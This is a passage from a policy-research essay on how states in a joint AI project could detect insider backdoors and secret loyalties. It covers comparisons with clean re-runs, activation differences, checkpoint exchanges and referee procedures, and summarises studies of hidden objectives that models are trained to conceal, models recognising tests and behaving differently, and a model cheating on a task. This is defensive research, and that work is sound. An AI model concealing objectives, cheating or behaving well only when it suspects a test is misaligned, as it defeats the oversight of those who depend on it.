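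Looking at each prompt separately works better. Honest re-runs of the 1B models produced only one complete reversal in 240,825 comparisons. At that rate, 3 million prompts would produce about 12 innocent reversals, and the backdoor would add about three. Investigators could easily read those 15 or so conversations, whereas without a second model they would have had to judge all 3 million.

This calculation is optimistic. It relies on a single observed reversal in small models, so the true number of innocent cases could be several times higher. Chang and colleagues also sampled 20 answers to each prompt, which for 3 million prompts would mean 60 million answers from each model. And the backdoor might not involve refusals at all. If it introduced a subtle security flaw into a program, comparing refusals would not reveal it.

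Random prompts are also unlikely to include a trigger that the insider chose for its rarity. Black-box audits have failed to find some secret loyalties that researchers trained into models. Testing with a larger number of ordinary prompts wouldn't necessarily help.

### Searching with a clean model beside the suspect one

The second party can send both models inputs chosen with a particular threat in mind, not just random prompts, and use its clean model as a reference.

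Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, tested this kind of search, which they call differential auditing. One team prepared pairs of models that performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks, but one model in each pair had a hidden fault. A second team tried to identify the faulty model and the fault. They played six rounds, and the first team offered hints in each, though the second team didn't always use them.

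| Hidden fault | Found without a hint | Found with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier mislabels pictures with a trigger | Right model in 43% to 82% of cases, depending on the method | Right model in up to 100% of cases |
| Image classifier is easy to fool with altered pictures | Right model every time | — |
| Language model has secret instructions about a user | The full instructions | — |
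| Language model promises cures for incurable diseases | Slightly more errors on science questions | More happy endings in stories about cancer |
| Language model promotes a brand | More errors on geography questions | Company names on the brand's theme |
| Language model lacks knowledge of Harry Potter | Nothing | Which model lacked the knowledge |

The searchers learned little about the three language models with altered weights without a hint. Several ways of comparing the models' internals failed even when the searchers had a hint. In the brand case, they learned more by talking to the models about suitable subjects than by analysing the weights or activations.

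A state that suspects an insider usually has some idea of whom he works for and what that employer would want, which gives it a hint. It can ask both models about a border dispute, or have both write encryption code for each member's ministries. Unlike the searchers in the experiment, it also knows which model is its own. But its two models will differ in many ways unrelated to tampering. The experiment was also small, with language models of at most 7 billion parameters and a single example of each fault.

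The method that worked in the Harry Potter round could be especially useful, because it doesn't require the models to write anything. The searchers measured how probable each model considered the same phrases from a large collection of text. For a passage $x$, the comparison amounts to

$$S(x) = \log p_A(x) - \log p_B(x)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to it. Passages with the largest differences go to a human reader. A second party with several re-runs could go further and divide $S(x)$ by how much the same quantity varies between them, so that passages on which honest models often disagree no longer crowd out the rest. This should be much cheaper than generating answers, but a backdoor would show up only if the collection included something close to its trigger.

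A different experiment tested whether investigators could discover a single model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. A member state of a joint project should normally have the weights and the training data, as the first three teams did.

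In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later made a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They had an automated interrogator question it 100 times at each stage of training. It often admitted the objective at the earlier stages, but almost never after the final stage, which trained it to keep the objective secret. Two less direct ways of questioning it, which had occasionally worked on the original model, also stopped working.

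The second party should therefore question the official project's intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished model. An insider might have waited until late in training to teach the model to conceal something, so an earlier checkpoint might still reveal it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the finished model with a sparse autoencoder that someone else had trained on an ordinary Llama model. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a flaw, though it also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. They didn't repeat the contest between teams of auditors, so they aren't sure that finding this feature would have led anyone to the objective.

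But the model hid only the reason for its behaviour. Its answers still contained numbers with unnecessary decimal places, unrequested film recommendations and appeals to vote. An auditor looking at that model alone might have dismissed these as quirks. A clean second model would not have had them, so counting decimal places in the two sets of answers would have revealed a difference to investigate. This comparison would not help if the quirks came from a reward model that both parties used.

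### Traces of narrow training

The traces that training on a narrow subject leaves in a model's activations can also guide the search. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had learned something specific, such as a set of false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 random samples of text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

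$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of sample $i$. The researchers then translated the average difference into the words it most resembled. They also added this average difference to the tuned model's activations as the model wrote, which made the text resemble the training data.

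An AI agent that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. With no questions, it did so for 82%. An agent that could only converse with the models identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. Specific details were harder to identify. The agent with the results got most of them right for only 30% of the models, and the conversation-only agent did so for 1%. One of the 33 models had learned a preference for cats from numbers generated by a teacher model, and the agent with the results discovered this without asking the model any questions.

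Minder and colleagues also compared the tuned model with the original base model instead of its immediate predecessor. The agent did about as well, even though the difference then included all of the ordinary post-training. This is encouraging for a second party, which always has the base.

A clean re-run might be an even better reference than the base model. Subtracting its activations would remove most of the effects of honest post-training, leaving the tampering and the ordinary variation between runs. No published work seems to have tested this.

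The traces fade when the training data is more varied. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten narrow ones weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent reliably identified even the general subject. The broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by always making text about cakes more likely.

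This method is therefore best at catching an undeclared extra stage of training on one subject, such as a short run an insider added after the official post-training. It would probably miss a few hundred poisoned examples among 866,000 clean ones, a mixture thousands of times more dilute than the one the agents failed on. Auditing the data or replaying the run is more likely to catch such examples.

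### Models that suspect a test

All tests of behaviour assume that the model acts in a test as it would in use, but current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

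Suspecting that it is being tested may not, by itself, change a model's behaviour much. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look good. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Its results improved if the description was right and worsened if it was wrong.

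A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) fits this pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task that offered an obvious way to do so. With an added sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence indicated both that the task was a test and what it measured. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

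An official model with a secret loyalty may recognise a loyalty test and behave well. The second party's clean model behaves well too, so comparing the two does not reveal the tampering. Two untampered models could also cause a false alarm if they interpret a test's purpose differently and so behave differently. Where the models write out their reasoning, the second party should check what each one thought the test was measuring before interpreting a difference in behaviour.

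The best remedy is to test with real requests from the official model's records, in the setting where people use it. Long tasks are harder to compare this way, because two models that take different first steps soon face different situations. The second party can avoid this problem by restoring the recorded situation at many points and comparing only the next action each model takes. That works for a backdoor that causes a single bad action, but could miss a loyalty that a model pursues through many small steps, each reasonable by itself.

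## What to do when the models differ

When the official model fails an agreed test, nobody knows which of the two models is unusual, or whether anyone did anything wrong. The checks that need the fewest resources should come first, because they can catch mistakes that would invalidate the more demanding ones. Researchers have tried most of the individual steps, usually on small models. No group of states is known to have followed the whole sequence, so the order here is a proposal.

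Before anyone asks questions, both parties should publish hashes of their checkpoints, data files, code and logs. Otherwise an insider who still works on the project could alter these files to hide any tampering. The second party should also publish a hash of the prompts that made it suspicious, but not the prompts themselves. It can then prove that it didn't change the prompts later, without revealing them to the insider.

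### Ruling out mistakes

The parties should first retest both models on the same type of chip, with the same software and the same judge. They should use new prompts of the same kind, because some of the prompts that first showed a difference probably did so by chance.

The next step is to compare versions, which has to happen before anyone else repeats the training. Chang and colleagues had a false alarm because a model card named the wrong base checkpoint. A third team that trusted the same card would have made the same mistake and seemed to confirm the accusation.

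The order of the data also needs checking, because ordinary training software can change it when the number of chips changes. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by computing one fixed sequence from the seed and the list of data files, from which each chip takes its share. To help detect undeclared data, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a signed record of every update, which an investigator can use to check whether a particular example was used in training. The software slowed the training of a 2B model by at most 19%. But it relies on a disguised program that the trainer supposedly can't forge, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is an insider backed by an intelligence service.

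If the difference remains, a third party should repeat the run. This helps only when the difference is much larger than the run-to-run spread, since one of three honest models always looks like the odd one out. With a large difference, there are three possible results:

- The third model resembles the second party's. The official run probably departed from its declared recipe, unless both outsiders made the same mistake.
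- It resembles the official model. The second party should look for a fault, or an insider, in its own run.
- It resembles neither. The recipe probably leaves out something important, or honest runs vary more than anyone thought.

### Exchanging checkpoints

The parties now need to find the stage where the difference arises. They can start without any new training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) traces how models come to prefer summaries that misrepresent their source. It takes summaries written by the finished model and scores the same ones with the base, SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints. Investigators could do this with a suspicious answer $a$ and an ordinary answer $b$ to the same prompt, and follow

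$$\log p(a) - \log p(b)$$

from stage to stage in both projects. The stage where the two projects separate is the one to examine first.

A difference that appears in one stage can be caused by an earlier one. Because a single sequence of SFT, DPO and RL can't separate a stage's own effects from those of earlier stages, Liu and colleagues started the same final stage from eleven SFT checkpoints with different political leanings. When the sequence included RL, some leanings were so persistent that no mixture of opinions in the final stage restored the balance. The order SFT, DPO, RL preserved the original leaning most.

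The project and the second party could separate the stages in a similar way by exchanging checkpoints. Each would continue training from the other's SFT model. Nobody seems to have published such an exchange as a way to investigate tampering.

In an invented example, the official model uses a weak key in 30% of the encryption programs it writes for one ministry, and the second party's model does so in 2%. With three stages and two parties, there are eight possible combinations, two of which are the existing models.

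| SFT by | DPO by | RL by | Programs with a weak key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Project | Project | 30% |
| Second party | Second party | Second party | 2% |
| Project | Second party | Second party | 3% |
| Project | Project | Second party | 28% |
| Second party | Project | Project | 2% |
| Second party | Second party | Project | 3% |
| Project | Second party | Project | 2% |
| Second party | Project | Second party | 2% |

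Only one of the six new combinations reproduces the flaw. It starts from the project's DPO checkpoint and uses the second party's RL, so the flaw doesn't require the project's RL.

There are two likely explanations. The project's SFT may leave a slight tendency that its DPO amplifies, much as DPO amplified a tiny difference in refusals for Chang and colleagues, and this could be entirely innocent. Or someone may have altered the original DPO checkpoint, by editing its weights or adding undeclared examples, without doing so again when the project repeated DPO for the exchange. The successful combination is the only new one that uses the original checkpoint.

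To find out which, the project can repeat DPO from its own SFT checkpoint, with the original seed and with observers present. If the flaw returns, it comes from the project's SFT checkpoint, data, code or machines. If it doesn't, the original DPO checkpoint probably contains something that the declared training doesn't produce. Neither result would show who was responsible or whether they acted deliberately. The exchange also concerns only this flaw, so the project's RL could still have introduced another.

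For a model like the 32B Olmo 3 Instruct, the six new combinations require two DPO runs and six RL runs, which take about 36,000 GPU-hours and cost $54,000 to $107,000. If the flaw is visible before RL, the parties can do only the two DPO runs, which cost less than $5,000. If the difference were closer to the run-to-run spread, they would have to repeat every combination several times.

People repeating the post-training shouldn't use a smaller model to save money, because the same stage can have different effects at different sizes. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures how much each stage narrows the range of likely continuations when OLMo 2 models write stories. SFT narrowed the range by 42% in the 7B model and 15% in the 13B model, while DPO narrowed it by 21% in the 7B model and 26% in the 13B model.

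### Narrowing the dispute to one training step

If the training is deterministic, the parties can go much further than finding the stage. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted a method called refereed delegation to machine learning. Two trainers do the same job, and if their results differ, they compare checkpoint hashes much as in the binary search described earlier. But the search continues down to a single operation, which a referee with very little computing power can check:

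1. In each round, the trainers send the referee hashes of, say, 100 checkpoints, then repeat only the stretch where they first differ, until they reach a single step. For a run of 10,000 steps, this takes two rounds.
2. For that step, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
3. If they disagree about which operation it should be, the referee checks the declared model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces where it came from. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that one operation.

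With $N$ checkpoints in each round, the trainers repeat at most this share of the run:

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

This is about 1% for 100 checkpoints. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes.

Unlike a comparison of two finished models, refereed delegation can identify which party departed from the declared training. If at least one trainer is honest, the referee accepts the correct result, but if both cheat in different ways, the referee catches one and accepts the other's wrong result. Like any replay, the method can't reveal that the declared data was poisoned.

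Making training reproducible slows it down. On single GPUs, Arun and colleagues' software made LoRA fine-tuning of an 8B model take 126% longer. Donaghy and colleagues later made pretraining reproducible across 48 GPUs, at about one fifth of the normal speed. Both groups wanted identical results on different types of hardware, which slows training far more than determinism on one type does.

The method fails when training isn't deterministic, because even a rounding difference changes the hash. Two honest parties with different chips would probably disagree from the first step, so the search would stop there. The referee would then recompute one operation and side with whichever party's chip rounds the same way as the referee's, without ever examining a poisoned example at step 6,000.

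*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact agreement with a tolerance, based on measurements of how much each operation's results vary between four types of Nvidia GPU. The search follows the first part of the calculation where the difference exceeds the tolerance. When it reaches a single operation, the referee either applies a mathematical limit on rounding errors or asks a committee to vote. Attackers who knew the measured tolerances never succeeded against them, but against the looser mathematical limit they succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on an 8B model.

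Yao and colleagues tested the outputs of finished models, but in training, rounding differences carry over from each step to the next, so two honest parties soon have different inputs as well as different outputs. *OVIG* limits this buildup by starting every replayed stretch from the official checkpoint, which makes it the better choice for training that isn't deterministic.

### Rules to agree on before the run

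The members should set their thresholds before training starts, because afterwards each will prefer the threshold that suits it. In *OVIG*, the tolerance is public before the provider begins.

Choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms is partly a political decision. In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. States in a joint AI project may disagree just as much about the rate, but they will find it easier to bargain before one of them is accused of tampering.

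The rules should also allow a verdict of "inconclusive". Deep Cuts' *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* quotes the head of the test-ban treaty organisation on two disputed events. The organisation's sensors can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were far smaller, so the data couldn't show what had caused them. On-site inspections might have helped, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. A joint project should therefore give investigators the right, from the beginning, to see logs and checkpoints and to question staff.

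The process for resolving a difference also needs deadlines. In Yao and colleagues' procedure, a party that doesn't respond in time loses the round. That would be harsh on a state that has lost a file by accident, but if missing records have no consequences, a guilty project can hide its tampering by claiming to have lost its logs.

The project must also decide who will judge a dispute. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a neutral secretariat for AI, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. They expect recruitment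 to be difficult, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 or more.

The members could vote instead, as committees do in *OVIG* and *TAO*, but this is a weaker alternative because two allies in a three-member project could outvote the third. Deterministic records matter most in such a project, because with them, one honest trainer and a reliable referee are enough.

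*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty modelled partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives disputes to an Executive Council, which can hold closed technical sessions. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. A joint project would do better to separate these tasks, with technical experts establishing which stage or step went wrong and the member governments then deciding what to do about it.

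### Weighing a false accusation against a missed alteration

A false accusation could break up the project and damage relations between its members for years, while a missed alteration could put a backdoor into every government that uses the model. Which is worse depends on what the members do after a failed test.

Suppose that there is a 2% chance that someone tampered with a given model, that the test catches 60% of tampering, and that it fails 5% of honest models. These figures are also invented. The probability of tampering after a failed test is then

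$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.6}{0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 20\%$$

At a 20% probability of tampering, a response is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent if there was tampering is more than four times the harm it would do if there wasn't. Delaying the release by a week probably meets that standard, but a public accusation doesn't. A second, independent failure, for example on stretches of training that nobody had checked before, would raise the probability to about 75%.

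Baker and colleagues suggest a similar escalation for ambiguous findings under an AI agreement. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate a specific question, apply more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause, and finally impose partial penalties.

People disagree about whether unchallenged violations or false alarms deserve more attention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want certain anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to request special inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. A reader commenting on Naci's *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* worries that a cheater could stay within the normal noise while repeated false alarms teach the inspectors to ignore anomalies.

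Both worries are reasonable, and a joint project can address them by automatically starting a confidential investigation whenever a test fails. No state then has to accuse another, and the investigators expect most alarms to have innocent causes. But they must still finish each investigation and record the cause, or they will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Financial penalties are unlikely to deter a state. *OVIG* requires a deposit that the provider loses if it fails an audit, and gives a formula for its minimum size. If a backdoor were worth $1 billion to a state and the audit had a 20% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be about $4 billion.

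Proof of tampering doesn't show which government, if any, was responsible. An insider may have acted alone, and a backdoor that favours one member could be another member's attempt to frame it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations and treating their compliance as evidence. A government that reports a violation on its own territory is less likely to be complicit than one that should have noticed and said nothing. This works only if the project doesn't punish members for reporting problems in their own runs.

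### Which model to use

While a failed test is being investigated, the safest model to use is usually the previous official version, if it passed its own checks. The second party's model shouldn't automatically go into service, because it may be the altered one, and a state could raise a false alarm to get everyone to use its model.

The members should wait to release the new version at least until the repeated measurement and the version check are finished, which should take days. The rules should limit any longer delay, so that no member can block the project indefinitely by raising one suspicion after another. If the members need the new model urgently, they can use it except for tasks where they suspect tampering, such as writing encryption code. They could also run both models on important requests and have people examine the cases where the answers differ, though this would double the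 computing required and many of the differences would not come from tampering.

Once the investigators find the faulty stage, the members can repeat the training from the last checkpoint they all accept. If the training is deterministic, each member can do this separately, and they release the result only if all the hashes match. An insider would then have to alter every run in the same way, or hide the change in something all the members share.

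If training isn't deterministic, several members could each train a model and publish its hash. They could then compare the models, exclude any that stand out, and choose one of the rest by public lottery. If an insider had altered one of five models without anyone noticing, there would be only a 20% chance that it would be released. Nobody seems to have tried this, and members would have to give up the common practice of releasing the best of several runs.
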